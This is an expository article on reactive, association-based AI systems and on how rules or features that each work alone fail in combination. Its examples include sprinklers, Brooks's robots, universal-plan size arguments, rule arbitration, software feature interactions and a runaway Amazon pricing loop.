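# Reactive, association-based AI systems and unexpected actions from combinations of inputs

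## What it means to act by association

In artificial intelligence, a reactive system picks its next action from the present input, and perhaps from some stored state, without predicting the action's consequences. It works by association, meaning that a stored or learned link makes a response more or less likely when a particular input, or some feature of an input, is present. Thermostats are reactive systems, and so are many robots and computer-game characters. Whether the neural networks behind today's chatbots are reactive is disputed. Reactive systems are quick and often dependable. Their characteristic weakness is that a system may respond well to each of two inputs but badly to both together, and nobody may notice until the two coincide.

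A thermostat is the standard everyday example of acting by association. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of how to make advanced AI benevolent, describes one that starts the air conditioning when a house reaches 74 degrees Fahrenheit and the heating when it reaches 72. This keeps the house near 73 degrees, but the thermostat doesn't predict what the air conditioning will do to the room. If an electrician crossed the wires so that the furnace started at 74 degrees, the thermostat would keep heating a hot house. Yudkowsky calls the thermostat's behaviour goal-oriented because it steers the world towards a describable state. He reserves the term goal-oriented cognition for a mind that pictures the state it wants, predicts where its actions would lead and chooses accordingly. Such a mind's choices depend on its beliefs about cause and effect. If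 it wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire, but once it learns that water makes sponges wet and fire doesn't, it will use water.

Looking ahead means predicting what an action will lead to, and judging that outcome, before acting. Shakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, worked this way. As Brooks recounts in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Shakey sensed its surroundings and built a model of them, and a planner then used only that model to find a path for the robot. A reactive robot in the same room would turn away from a wall simply because the wall was close.

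A system can store a record of its past without looking ahead. In *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, Bryson describes a robot that patrols office corridors and has to pass through one junction more than once per round. What it senses at the junction is not enough to determine which way to go, so it also needs some record of where it has been.

A system can also learn from consequences without looking ahead. The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when they lifted a lever, and the cats learned to lift it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* traces a direct line from that work to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, the program stores links between situations and actions, or an estimate of how much reward each action tends to bring in the long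 run. It has no model for testing an action before taking it. A stored estimate is a limited kind of forecast, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp, but the estimate contains no information about which events will follow.

### The forms a policy can take

A system's policy is its whole mapping from situations to actions, and it can take many forms. For a garden sprinkler with one sensor for dry soil and another for frost, the policy could be a lookup table that lists an action for every combination of readings. It could also be a set of if-then rules, such as "if the soil is dry, open the valve". One rule covers many situations, and when several rules apply at once, the system needs arbitration, a procedure for choosing among their responses. With a weighted sum, the system multiplies each reading by a positive or negative weight, adds the results, and opens the valve if the total passes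 a threshold. An associative memory stores past situations with their responses, then responds to a new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. In a trained network, layers of simple units pass numbers forward through connections whose strengths come from training on examples. A language model is a very large network of this sort, and its response is the next word or piece of a word.

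Any of these could run the same sprinkler in the same way on an ordinary day. They differ in generalisation, which is how a system responds to situations that its designers or its training did not cover. A table has no response if the row is missing. The other forms nearly always produce one, because a broad rule applies, the numbers add up to some total, or some stored case is the nearest. This is useful, but it also means that a system can take a confident action that no one chose for it.

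### Interaction failure and its order

Suppose the sprinkler has only the rule about dry soil, and its designer has watched it through a summer of dry spells and through a few frosty nights when the ground was wet.

| Soil | Air | Valve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moist | Mild | Closed | Fine |
| Dry | Mild | Open | Fine |
| Moist | Frost | Closed | Fine |
| Dry | Frost | Open | Ice on the path |

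The last row is an interaction failure, in which a system responds acceptably to each of several inputs alone but wrongly to them together. Dry soil always comes with some temperature, so "alone" means that the other inputs have their ordinary values. If 0 stands for an input's ordinary value and 1 for its unusual one, the policy is acceptable at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) and wrong at (1,1).

The order of an interaction is the number of inputs that must take particular values at once for the failure to appear. In the sprinkler example the order is two, because ice forms when the soil is dry and the air is freezing. Suppose the designer adds a cut-out that keeps the valve shut in frost, but the sprinkler also has a holiday setting that bypasses the cut-out and lets the soil sensor control the valve. Ice then forms only when the soil is dry, the air is freezing and the owner is away. The order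 is now three, and the repair has made the fault rarer and harder to find, since it appears in only one of the eight possible situations.

Other faults can also leave ice on the path. If the designer set the sprinkler to keep the lawn as green as possible, but the owner also cares about the water bill, the goal is wrong. The system will waste water on any mild dry day, and so would a perfect planner with the same goal. If the soil sensor sticks at "dry", the system responds appropriately to a false reading. If floodwater pushes the sensor to a value that nobody provided for, that one new input is enough to cause trouble. In an interaction failure, the goal may be sound, the sensors accurate and every individual reading familiar. Returning any one of the inputs involved to its ordinary value makes the response acceptable again. Real accidents can combine several of these faults.

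### The adding machine

Interaction failures surprise people partly because a run of good responses looks like evidence of a purpose. In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, an adding machine moving through a mathematical universe reaches the number 62 and adds 5 to make 67. One such event means little, since the machine might add 5 to everything. But then it adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. An observer concludes that the machine is aiming at 67 and correctly predicts that it will add 3 to 64. Later it reaches 61 and adds 8, which makes 69 instead of 67.

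| Number met | Machine adds | Total | Needed to reach 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 67 | 7 |
| 61 | 8 | 69 | 6 |
| 62 | 5 | 67 | 5 |
| 63 | 4 | 67 | 4 |
| 64 | 3 | 67 | 3 |
| 65 | 2 | 67 | 2 |
| 66 | 1 | 67 | 1 |

The machine adds by reflex, without ever subtracting a number from 67. In Yudkowsky's telling, it descends from a random crawler that acquired, by mutation, the reflex of adding 4 to 63. Because reaching 67 helped its line reproduce, later generations picked up reflexes for 60, 62, 64, 65 and 66, one at a time, but no ancestor acquired the right one for 61.

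The observer's mistake is easy to make. "It aims at 67" is a formula that covers every number: add 67 − *n* to any number *n*. The machine's reflexes match this formula for six numbers but need not match it for the seventh. Even the successful prediction about 64 was weaker evidence than it seemed, because 64 had a working reflex. Yudkowsky borrows a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides and calls the machine an "adaptation-executer", not a "fitness-maximizer". If the best total changed from 67 to 68, a machine with a general subtraction mechanism would need one alteration, whereas this one would have to change reflex by reflex.

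Strictly, 61 is a single input that triggers a bad reflex, so this is not an interaction failure. But an observer can make the same error about combinations of inputs. Someone who thinks the sprinkler is trying to look after the garden will expect it to hold off watering in a dry frost, as a gardener would, and will see no reason to check.

### Why designers choose reactive systems

Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the dominant view in AI in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot's control system should have a sensing part, a planning part and an execution part. Shakey, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse had all followed this pattern. Brooks points out that these robots ran "excruciatingly slowly", even though they had the most powerful computers available and worked in mostly static surroundings that people had partly engineered for them. Most of the computing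 time went into perception and into building the world model that planning relied on, and relatively little went into planning itself.

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed building robots in layers of behaviour instead. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. The designer debugs the lowest layer thoroughly and never alters it again. Each new layer can read and suppress signals from the layers below, which go on running. The avoidance module treats every point the sonar detects as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces to the pull of the desired heading and sends a movement command if the resulting force is large enough. This calculation is roughly a weighted sum and involves no prediction of where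 the robot will end up.

The robot wandered around laboratory areas and computer rooms that nobody had simplified for it. It could act at once because it didn't have to finish a map first. Its parts were simple enough to debug one by one. When a higher layer failed to produce a result in time, the lower layers still did something sensible. Brooks later added that a complete model of the world is impossible to obtain, and that a robot does not need one to act competently. His approach still allowed some models. The 1986 scheme reserved a higher layer for building maps and planning routes, and the historical study *Intelligence without Representation* quotes Brooks's reply to critics that a robot may contain "partial models of the world".

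Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as humans know, a mind can behave coherently only by modelling reality and the results of actions. Brooks held instead that coherent behaviour can emerge from separate parts interacting with the world, and that the complexity an observer sees may belong to the environment. The robots support Brooks's view for wandering and avoidance. But the adding machine also behaves coherently for six numbers out of seven, which leaves open who ensures that it handles the seventh correctly.

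The designer of a reactive system, or the training or evolution that takes the designer's place, mostly determines how the system acts. Bryson observes that an agent with no time to search for a good action while it runs needs most of that search done beforehand, so designers have to anticipate the contingencies that will matter. There are usually far too many to list. Even simple layers of behaviour can combine in complicated ways. Bryson reports that arbitration between behaviours became exponentially harder to program as designers added more, and more complicated, behaviours, and calls this one of the two main reasons robots of this type stopped becoming more sophisticated.

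### Is deep learning associative?

Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, now produces policies far larger than anyone could write by hand. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that this training vindicates a modest form of associationism, the old theory that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. The network produces an output, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the correct one, and gradient descent shifts each connection strength slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For a language model, the correct output is the word that actually occurs in the text, so no one has to label anything. Rothschild picks out two features that associationists had always insisted on. The same mechanism works for vision, language and games, and it learns gradually from its errors, much as animals do in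 conditioning experiments according to the influential Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972.

Rothschild limits the claim to training. In Rothschild's view, the finished network is not itself associationist, because its step-by-step work on hard problems is much closer to reasoning than to conditioning. The network's architecture also adds structure that associationists never envisaged. For instance, a vision network has to treat every small patch of an image the same way, whatever its training examples contain.

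Others dispute the label on different grounds. On the strict definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two mental states form an associative structure when activating one brings about the other with no step in between. A network of weighted links looks purely associative on this definition, but it can also implement an ordinary computer program, so the links alone do not show what the network as a whole is doing. Critics such as Jerry Fodor and C. R. Gallistel think that a theory that adds error correction gives up the simplicity that made associationism distinctive, while its defenders consider the addition a refinement. The same entry describes a 2023 experiment by Lake and Baroni, who trained networks on many related tasks and found that the networks could then correctly interpret new combinations of familiar elements. If that result holds widely, trained networks need not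 fail on unfamiliar combinations, though the result depended on a special kind of training.

How a system picks an action matters more for predicting its failures than how the network inside it acquired its links. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has a trained network that proposes moves and a search procedure that explores where those moves lead, so the program looks ahead even though the network alone is reactive. Language models are harder to classify. The network picks each piece of a word from the text so far, without trying out alternatives, but that text may include a prediction of what an action would cause before the model takes it. Whether to call the model reactive depends on whether the unit of action is each word or the completed action, and on whether the written prediction influences what the model does.

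## Why no one can list every situation in advance

To rule out interaction failures, a designer could list every situation in a table and approve a response to each. The table for the sprinkler with a holiday setting has eight rows. A system with 30 yes/no sensors has 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible combinations of readings, and a reviewer who checked one every second, day and night, would need 34 years. Each additional sensor doubles the work, because every existing row becomes two, one with the new sensor off and one with it on.

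| Yes/no sensors | Situations | Time to review at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 34 years |
| 31 | 2.15 billion | 68 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |

Faster machines are of limited help. A computer that checks a billion situations a second would get through every combination of readings from 30 sensors in about a second, but 60 sensors would take it more than 36 years. It would also need a way to determine the right response to each situation.

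### Universal plans

In the late 1980s, this arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute about how robots should decide what to do. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving a robot a reaction for every situation it might meet. A classical planner works out a sequence of actions from one known state of the world to the goal, whereas a universal plan starts from the goal alone, and the robot carries out different parts of it depending on what happens around it. A planning program builds the universal plan from descriptions of the available actions. It does most of the looking ahead before the robot moves, so the robot only has to react.

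*Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* (Schoppers, 1995), a patent, describes a test problem in which a robot arm must build a tower with block A on B on C while a "mischievous baby" flattens towers, snatches blocks and throws them at the robot. The robot may not touch the baby or snatch anything back. A fixed sequence of steps would fail at the first interference. With a universal plan, if the baby knocks A off B, the robot responds to A not being on B, as it would have done at the start.

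### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning*, Stanford researcher Matthew Ginsberg (1989) defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to basic actions. He thought that such plans would usually be too big to store. He supposed that a robot would store its plan as a circuit of simple logic gates, then compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits of a given size. If there are more plans than circuits, some plans have no circuit of that size.

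The argument assumes that the sensors are independent, so every combination of readings is a possible situation, and that together they provide enough information to determine the right action. With n yes/no sensors, there are then 2^n situations, and the plan must specify an action for each.

The number of possible policies grows quickly as sensors are added. The sprinkler's two sensors give four situations, and the valve can be open or closed in each, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible policies. Five sensors give 32 situations and 2^32 policies, more than four billion. In general, if n is the number of on/off sensors and a is the number of on/off actuators, a robot has 2^a combinations of actions to choose from in each of 2^n situations, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) possible policies.

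The number of circuits grows more slowly. A gate has two inputs and one output, and since its inputs can take four combinations of values, there are 16 types of gate. A circuit with g gates has 2g gate inputs and a actuators, and each of these can take its signal from any of the g gates or n sensors. There are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits. For every plan to have a circuit, this number must be at least as large as the number of plans. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns that requirement into:

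4g + (2g + a) × log(g + n) ≥ a × 2^n

Each added sensor doubles the right-hand side, while the left-hand side grows only a little faster than g. A system with 30 sensors and a single actuator needs about 20 million gates. Ginsberg gave the required number of gates as on the order of 2^n. The logarithm lowers that number somewhat, but the growth is still exponential. Settling for roughly correct actions doesn't generally help, because even deciding whether to act at all is the one-actuator case.

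The mathematics is sound, but it concerns arbitrary plans, and nearly all of those are lists with no pattern that would let one row help predict another. Ginsberg still had to persuade readers that useful plans also lack such patterns. He cited the problem of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! (362,880) situations, and chess, where shifting one piece by a square can change the best move. In the baby problem, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, possibly depending on whose baby it was.

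Ginsberg also saw that his argument could be used against planning programs, since a computer running one is itself a collection of gates. He answered that people evidently can work out what to do, and that a machine could copy their methods, provided the world behaves predictably.

### Structure, memory and variables

David Chapman, then a graduate student at MIT, used that proviso to argue that a world predictable enough for planning may also be predictable enough for a compact policy. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), he observed that the same counting argument would make vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is a more limited function, because many theoretically possible inputs never occur, and a system can sort the rest into categories and treat everything in a category the same way.

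Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem, in a day. It copies any stack of lettered blocks. Chapman demonstrated it on a scene of 45 blocks, which has 45!, or about 10^56, configurations. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, and its central circuit has only 152 gates.

Blockhead does this with a few visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image. One marks the block that Blockhead has to copy next. Another marks a block with the same letter, and a third moves up from there to the top of whatever pile is on that block. If the second and third markers are in the same place, nothing is on the block, and Blockhead moves it to the new stack. Otherwise, Blockhead moves the top block of the pile to the table and checks again. The procedure is the same whichever blocks are in the pile, so a handful of cases cover an enormous number of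 configurations.

Blockhead doesn't refute Ginsberg's theorem, because it breaks the theorem's assumptions. The markers store information from one moment to the next, so the same scene can lead to different actions. The count of 152 gates also leaves out the visual system, which in Chapman's program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson relied on sensors designed for the problem. Chapman's markers are more general, except for their ability to read letters. Blockhead does show that the number of situations is a poor guide to the size of a policy. Chapman conceded, though, that Pengi, an earlier video-game player with the same architecture, could not recognize certain kinds of novel situation.

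Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans as a cache, a store of answers worked out earlier. The robot trades memory for speed by storing reactions for whole classes of situations, so it needs less time to choose. Schoppers thought both extremes of this trade undesirable and argued only for using more memory than Ginsberg would. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, found some common ground by distinguishing pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from cached plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

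Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, estimated how much structure could reduce the size of a plan. On average, a plan covering w states of the world should grow as w/log w, which is hardly better than a full table. With N blocks, w is about N^N, yet actual universal plans for stacking blocks grew only as N^3. For ten blocks, ignoring constant factors, w/log w is roughly 300 million, while N^3 is 1,000.

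Schoppers attributed the saving to variables. A rule such as "if something is on block x, and x is needed, clear x" applies to any block, whereas a plain circuit needs separate wiring for A, B and C. In his general formula, using variables raises w/log w to a power below 1, and the more objects each variable can stand for, the lower that power is. The saving is therefore largest where many objects need the same treatment.

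### Small, fast and complete

None of this settled which tasks have enough structure. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) looked for a limit that would hold however cleverly a designer compressed the plan. They required only that the plan choose actions the robot can carry out and that, if the goal is reachable from the present state, following the plan eventually gets there, even by a roundabout route. They proved that universal plans cannot meet even these weak requirements for all planning problems while staying both small and fast, unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses. A plan is small and fast if its size, and the time it takes to choose an action, grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

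The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems into levels. The lowest level contains problems that a computer can solve quickly. The next includes those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution, a class called NP, and higher levels add further layers of "for every choice, there is a reply". If the hierarchy collapsed, the problems above some low level would be no harder than those on it. Computer scientists widely conjecture that the hierarchy does not collapse. A small, fast plan that always reached its goal would provide a short guide to solving a huge range of problems quickly, and experts believe no such guide exists.

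The proof encodes logic puzzles as planning problems. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true", and the solver must find settings of the variables that satisfy every condition. In the planning version, one kind of action permanently sets a variable to true or false, another ticks off a condition that the settings satisfy, and the goal is to tick off every condition. Because the starting state determines which puzzle the robot faces, a single plan for n variables has to handle every puzzle with n variables. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that the hierarchy would collapse if a short guide, quick to use, could solve every puzzle of a given size. The result holds however long the designer spends preparing the plan, and whether or not the plan uses Schoppers's variables.

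Relaxing the limit on either size or time removes the obstacle. If size doesn't matter, the designer can store the right action for every state in a branching tree. The system then finds the action by checking one sensor at a time, and 30 checks are enough to pick out one entry among a billion. If time doesn't matter, a short program can look ahead by running a complete planner at every step and carrying out the first action of the plan it finds.

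Even then, the planner has to find a shortest plan each time. Suppose the goal is to turn on switch p, and the planner always returns "flip the irrelevant switch q, then turn p on". Each plan works, but a robot that replans after every step will flip q forever.

Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their result too negatively, since it leaves room for small, fast plans in particular domains. Stacking blocks is one such domain, provided the plan need not use the fewest moves. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) had a language model write policies for standard planning problems, and its policy for stacking blocks has five rules and needs no search. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, is much harder. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there.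 No search-free policy of the kind they study can solve every solvable Sokoban task unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Their Sokoban policies therefore mark points where the program must try alternatives and backtrack.

Neural networks appear to face a similar divide. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) shows that simple network policies can stack any number of blocks, but concludes that a fixed-size network probably cannot solve Sokoban in general.

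### What compression leaves unchecked

A usable policy for a large domain has to be far shorter than a list of the situations it covers, so it has to ignore some of the differences between them. In a system with 30 yes/no sensors, a rule that mentions only two of them applies to 2^28 situations, about 268 million. The designer chooses the response to all of these at once, probably with a few typical cases in mind. Testing 10,000 different situations would cover about one in 107,000 of the 2^30 possible. The responses to the rest follow from general patterns in the policy, and nobody has checked them individually.

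"Compactness means structure", as Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson (2012) put it in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*. That structure belongs to the policy and may differ from the world's. In a trained network, nobody writes the regularities down. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises earlier research in which deep networks favoured simple functions, even when their connection strengths were random. This preference helps them generalise, because real data tend to have simple descriptions. It also suggests that a network is likely to extend its ordinary response to a rare exception if its training contained no example of that exception.

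Ignoring inputs is harmless when they are irrelevant, like the letters on the blocks that Blockhead clears away. It is often tolerable when the system can undo its mistakes, since it can remove a misplaced block and then react to the new situation. For some small policies, a designer can also prove that every response is acceptable. Ignoring inputs is dangerous when they matter only in certain combinations, particularly if the action is irreversible, such as pushing a box into a corner.

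Even if designers can plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies, as Ginsberg accepted, a system can routinely meet unusual combinations of inputs because there are so many of them, though each one is rare. Suppose that each of 30 sensors gives an unusual reading 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Any particular pair will give unusual readings together at only one moment in 10,000. But there are 435 pairs, and at least two sensors will be giving unusual readings at about one moment in 28.

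Checking every pair may not be enough either. Schoppers (1989), in his thesis *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, described how to build universal plans automatically. In a later patent, he called the thesis "incomplete, and in fact, partially incorrect", because its rules for ordering goals dealt with two at a time and could not determine the correct order for three or more. Suppose a two-handed robot has to end up holding a lamp, holding a cup and standing beside an open door. It can open the door while holding either the lamp or the cup, so no pair of goals has to come in a particular order. But if it picks up both objects first, it has no hand left for the door.

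## Rules that are sound alone and fail together

Each rule refers to only a few inputs, so several rules often apply at once. A designer can test each of a robot's 20 rules in an afternoon, but those rules form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. When several rules apply together, the robot's action depends on both the rules and the procedure that chooses among them.

### The rule cycle

Each rule has a condition (the "if" part) and an action (the "then" part). A program called an interpreter runs the rules in a repeating cycle. It compares every condition with the current sensor readings and any facts in the system's memory, then collects the rules whose conditions hold, called the triggered rules. If there are several, arbitration picks one or combines them. The system acts, which may change the world, the memory or both, and the interpreter starts again with the new readings.

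With fixed priority, the designer ranks the rules and the system follows the highest-ranked triggered rule. With most-specific-first arbitration, the system follows the triggered rule with the most conditions, on the assumption that a detailed rule is probably an exception to a general one. A blending system averages the responses of all the triggered rules.

The choice can matter as much as the rules themselves. Suppose a delivery cart in a hospital has three rules, in this order:

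| Rule | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Obstacle ahead | Steer 30 degrees right at 1 metre a second |
| Recharge | Battery low | Steer 30 degrees left, towards the charger, at 1 metre a second |
| Give way | Obstacle ahead and a person alongside | Stop |

One evening an empty bed blocks the corridor, a nurse is standing to the cart's right and the battery is low, so all three rules apply.

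| Arbitration | Rule that wins | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, in the order above | Avoid | Turns towards the nurse |
| Most specific first | Give way | Stops |
| Equal blend | None | Drives straight at the bed at 0.67 metres a second |

Averaging the three rules' outputs gives a steering angle of zero (from 30 degrees right, 30 degrees left and no steering) and a speed of 0.67 (from 1, 1 and 0). The cart therefore drives straight into the bed, although none of the rules alone would have sent it there.

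Moving "give way" to the top of the list would correct the fixed-priority version. Most-specific-first arbitration already gets this case right, but it ranks rules by their number of conditions, and a rule can have many conditions without being important. Suppose the designer later makes "recharge" more cautious by applying it only when the battery is low, the charger is in view and the charger is free. "Recharge" then has three conditions and "give way" has two, so "recharge" takes priority. If the person alongside is a visitor on the left, the cart will steer into the visitor.

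### Ranked and blended responses in a simulated animal

Blending can sometimes produce one action that serves two needs, an advantage the cart example doesn't show. An animal running from a hawk might do well to run towards its den. Toby Tyrrell built a simulated world to compare methods of arbitration. In it, a small animal has to eat, drink, keep clean, sleep at home, avoid predators and cliffs, and find mates, and its score is the number of times it mates in its life. Tyrrell judged the best method to be a network that keeps every need active at once and allows compromise actions.

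Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* compares a ranked system with Tyrrell's network. An animal using the ranked system attends to the most important drive that its situation triggers, with fleeing at the top, and mostly ignores the rest. Some drives, such as checking for predators, switch off for a few cycles after acting so that lower-ranked drives can act. Bryson ran both animals in Tyrrell's standard world and three variants, and then again with much less food.

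| World | Ranked | Blended | Ranked, scarce food | Blended, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 (altered visibility) | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 (poorer navigation) | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 (altered costs of acting) | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

The ranked animal did better in three of the four worlds, and its lead was larger when food was scarce. But Bryson tuned it over thousands of runs, while Tyrrell's network ran as he had left it. This makes the scores weaker evidence that ranking is the better method, though they still suggest that a ranked system can cope with many conflicting goals. The ranked system was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds to set, compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's network.

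Bryson's debugging record includes an early version with a rule to hold still if the animal saw a predator while under cover. Cats often killed the animal as it froze, so Bryson added an exception for cats. The animal also spent too much time in shelter. After Bryson weakened its preference for shelter, it sometimes wandered too far to find its den at nightfall, so Bryson added a rule to head home when it was getting lost. While chasing mates, the animal had accidents with cliffs and with other animals it had no reason to approach, so Bryson changed how it chose a direction during a chase.

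Some settings could not be fixed this way. If the animal reacted too readily to signs of predators, many of them imaginary, it had little time to mate, but if it reacted too little, it died young. Bryson tried to work out the effect of each of six thresholds separately and failed, because the effects were neither linear nor independent. Trying random combinations in 4,400 trials and retesting the best ones raised the average score by 25 per cent.

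### Two features and one phone call

Software engineers call this the feature interaction problem. A feature is a piece of behaviour that matters to a user, and different teams may build features without consulting one another. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the standard example, from telephone systems. Call forwarding sends a call that arrives on a busy line to another number. Call waiting holds the call and alerts the subscriber with a tone. Each works well alone, but when a subscriber has both and a call arrives on a busy line, the system has two incompatible instructions for handling it.

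Either response might be acceptable, and ranking the two features would resolve the conflict. But someone has to notice the conflict and decide which feature the subscriber would prefer. Neither team had any reason to address this in the specification for its own feature.

### A guarantee that another feature breaks

Arbitration is no help if the features never compete. Apel, Speidel and colleagues (2011), in *Feature-Aware Verification*, studied an email program whose optional features include encryption, decryption and automatic forwarding. The encryption feature comes with a guarantee that a message which starts out encrypted will never travel over the network unencrypted. The guarantee fails as follows:

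1. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message.
2. Bob's program decrypts it on arrival, as it should.
3. Bob has turned on forwarding, so the program sends the message on to Carol.
4. On the way out, the encryption feature looks for Carol's public key, which it needs in order to encrypt anything for her. Bob doesn't have it.
5. The message goes to Carol in plain text.

Each feature worked as designed. Forwarding passes on whatever arrives and has no record of whether the message was secret. Encryption protects outgoing mail when it has the recipient's key and otherwise lets the mail go out unencrypted. The failure is of order three because it occurs only when Alice's message is secret, Bob has forwarding turned on and Bob lacks Carol's key.

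*Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues, 2022) defines a cause in a way that makes this kind of counting exact. A group of settings is a cause of a fault if every permitted version of the system with those settings has the fault, and if dropping any one setting from the group would let in at least one version without the fault. The number of settings in the group is the order of the interaction. A cause can include the absence of something, like Carol's missing key. The definition doesn't find faults by itself, because applying it requires the set of versions that have the fault, and that set can grow exponentially with the number of features.

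To find the email fault automatically, Apel and colleagues wrote a small monitor for the encryption feature. It records whether each message was encrypted on arrival and reports an error if an encrypted message leaves unencrypted. The monitor doesn't refer to forwarding, so the encryption team could write it without knowing that forwarding exists. A program called a model checker then searches the states the system can reach for any route to the error. The method found every interaction in a specification of an email system that drew on experience at AT&T.

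The researchers also put all the features into one program, with an on/off variable for each, so that the model checker could cover every permitted combination in a single run instead of needing a separate program for each. This saved the most time when there were few or no faults to find. The check still depends on someone having written down the guarantee.

### Termination and confluence

Rules can also trigger one another. Database designers met this problem when they began attaching rules to databases so that a change to one record could automatically change others. In 1992, Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein described how to analyse such rules, before running them, for properties including termination and confluence.

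A set of rules terminates if, from any starting point, the cycle eventually reaches a state in which no rule is triggered. To check this, an analyst draws an arrow from one rule to another whenever the action of the first could trigger the second. If the arrows form no loops, a chain of triggering cannot reach the same rule twice, so it must end. Rules with a loop might run forever, but some still terminate. For example, a rule that cuts a price by 10 per cent whenever it is above £50 can trigger itself, but starting from £100 it stops after seven cuts, at £47.83.

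Rules are confluent if the final state is the same no matter which triggered rule runs first. Suppose one rule adds £100 to a salary and another raises it by 10 per cent. A salary of £1,000 becomes £1,210 if the £100 is added first and £1,200 if the percentage rise is applied first. Kästner and colleagues describe a similar clash between two blog plugins. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other turns the characters ":]" into a smiling face. If the weather plugin runs first, both work. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the last two characters of the tag, and readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiling face.

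Checking rules in pairs can be enough to establish confluence. If the rules terminate and any two rules give the same result in either order from every state, the order doesn't affect the final result, however many rules are triggered. Many useful rule sets fail this strict condition, but designers can still make the result predictable by ranking the rules that clash, which fixes their order.

A predictable result can still be bad. If a sprinkler's only rule is to water dry soil, its rule set terminates and is confluent, but the sprinkler ices the path whenever the soil is dry during a frost.

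### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In April 2011, the price of a new copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen had been watching the price climb, and the AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) reproduces his account. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new copies each cost well over a million dollars.

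Eisen worked out the rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and charged enough to cover buying profnath's copy if someone placed an order.

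Each rule is sensible against a rival whose price stays fixed. Against a rival fixed at $100, profnath would have moved to $99.83 and bordeebook to $127.06, and each would have stopped there. Together, the two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, in every round. Each seller's price change triggers the other's, and neither rule has a condition that would end the loop.

Eisen's observations fit these factors closely. Profnath's price on the first day was $1,730,045.91, and the rest of this table follows by multiplication, to the nearest dollar:

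| Round | Profnath | Bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

The next day, Eisen saw both copies priced at nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of each other, as expected just after profnath's second change. That evening, bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the calculated figure.

At 26.84 per cent a round, a price doubles about every three rounds. At one round a day, a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, or about seven and a half weeks. Whether the prices rise or fall depends only on whether the product of the two factors is above or below 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1 per cent instead of 27 per cent, the product would have been about 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero.

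The climb ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97, again about 1.27059 times profnath's price. Eisen thought somebody had finally noticed. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral much earlier, even if neither seller knew the other's rule.

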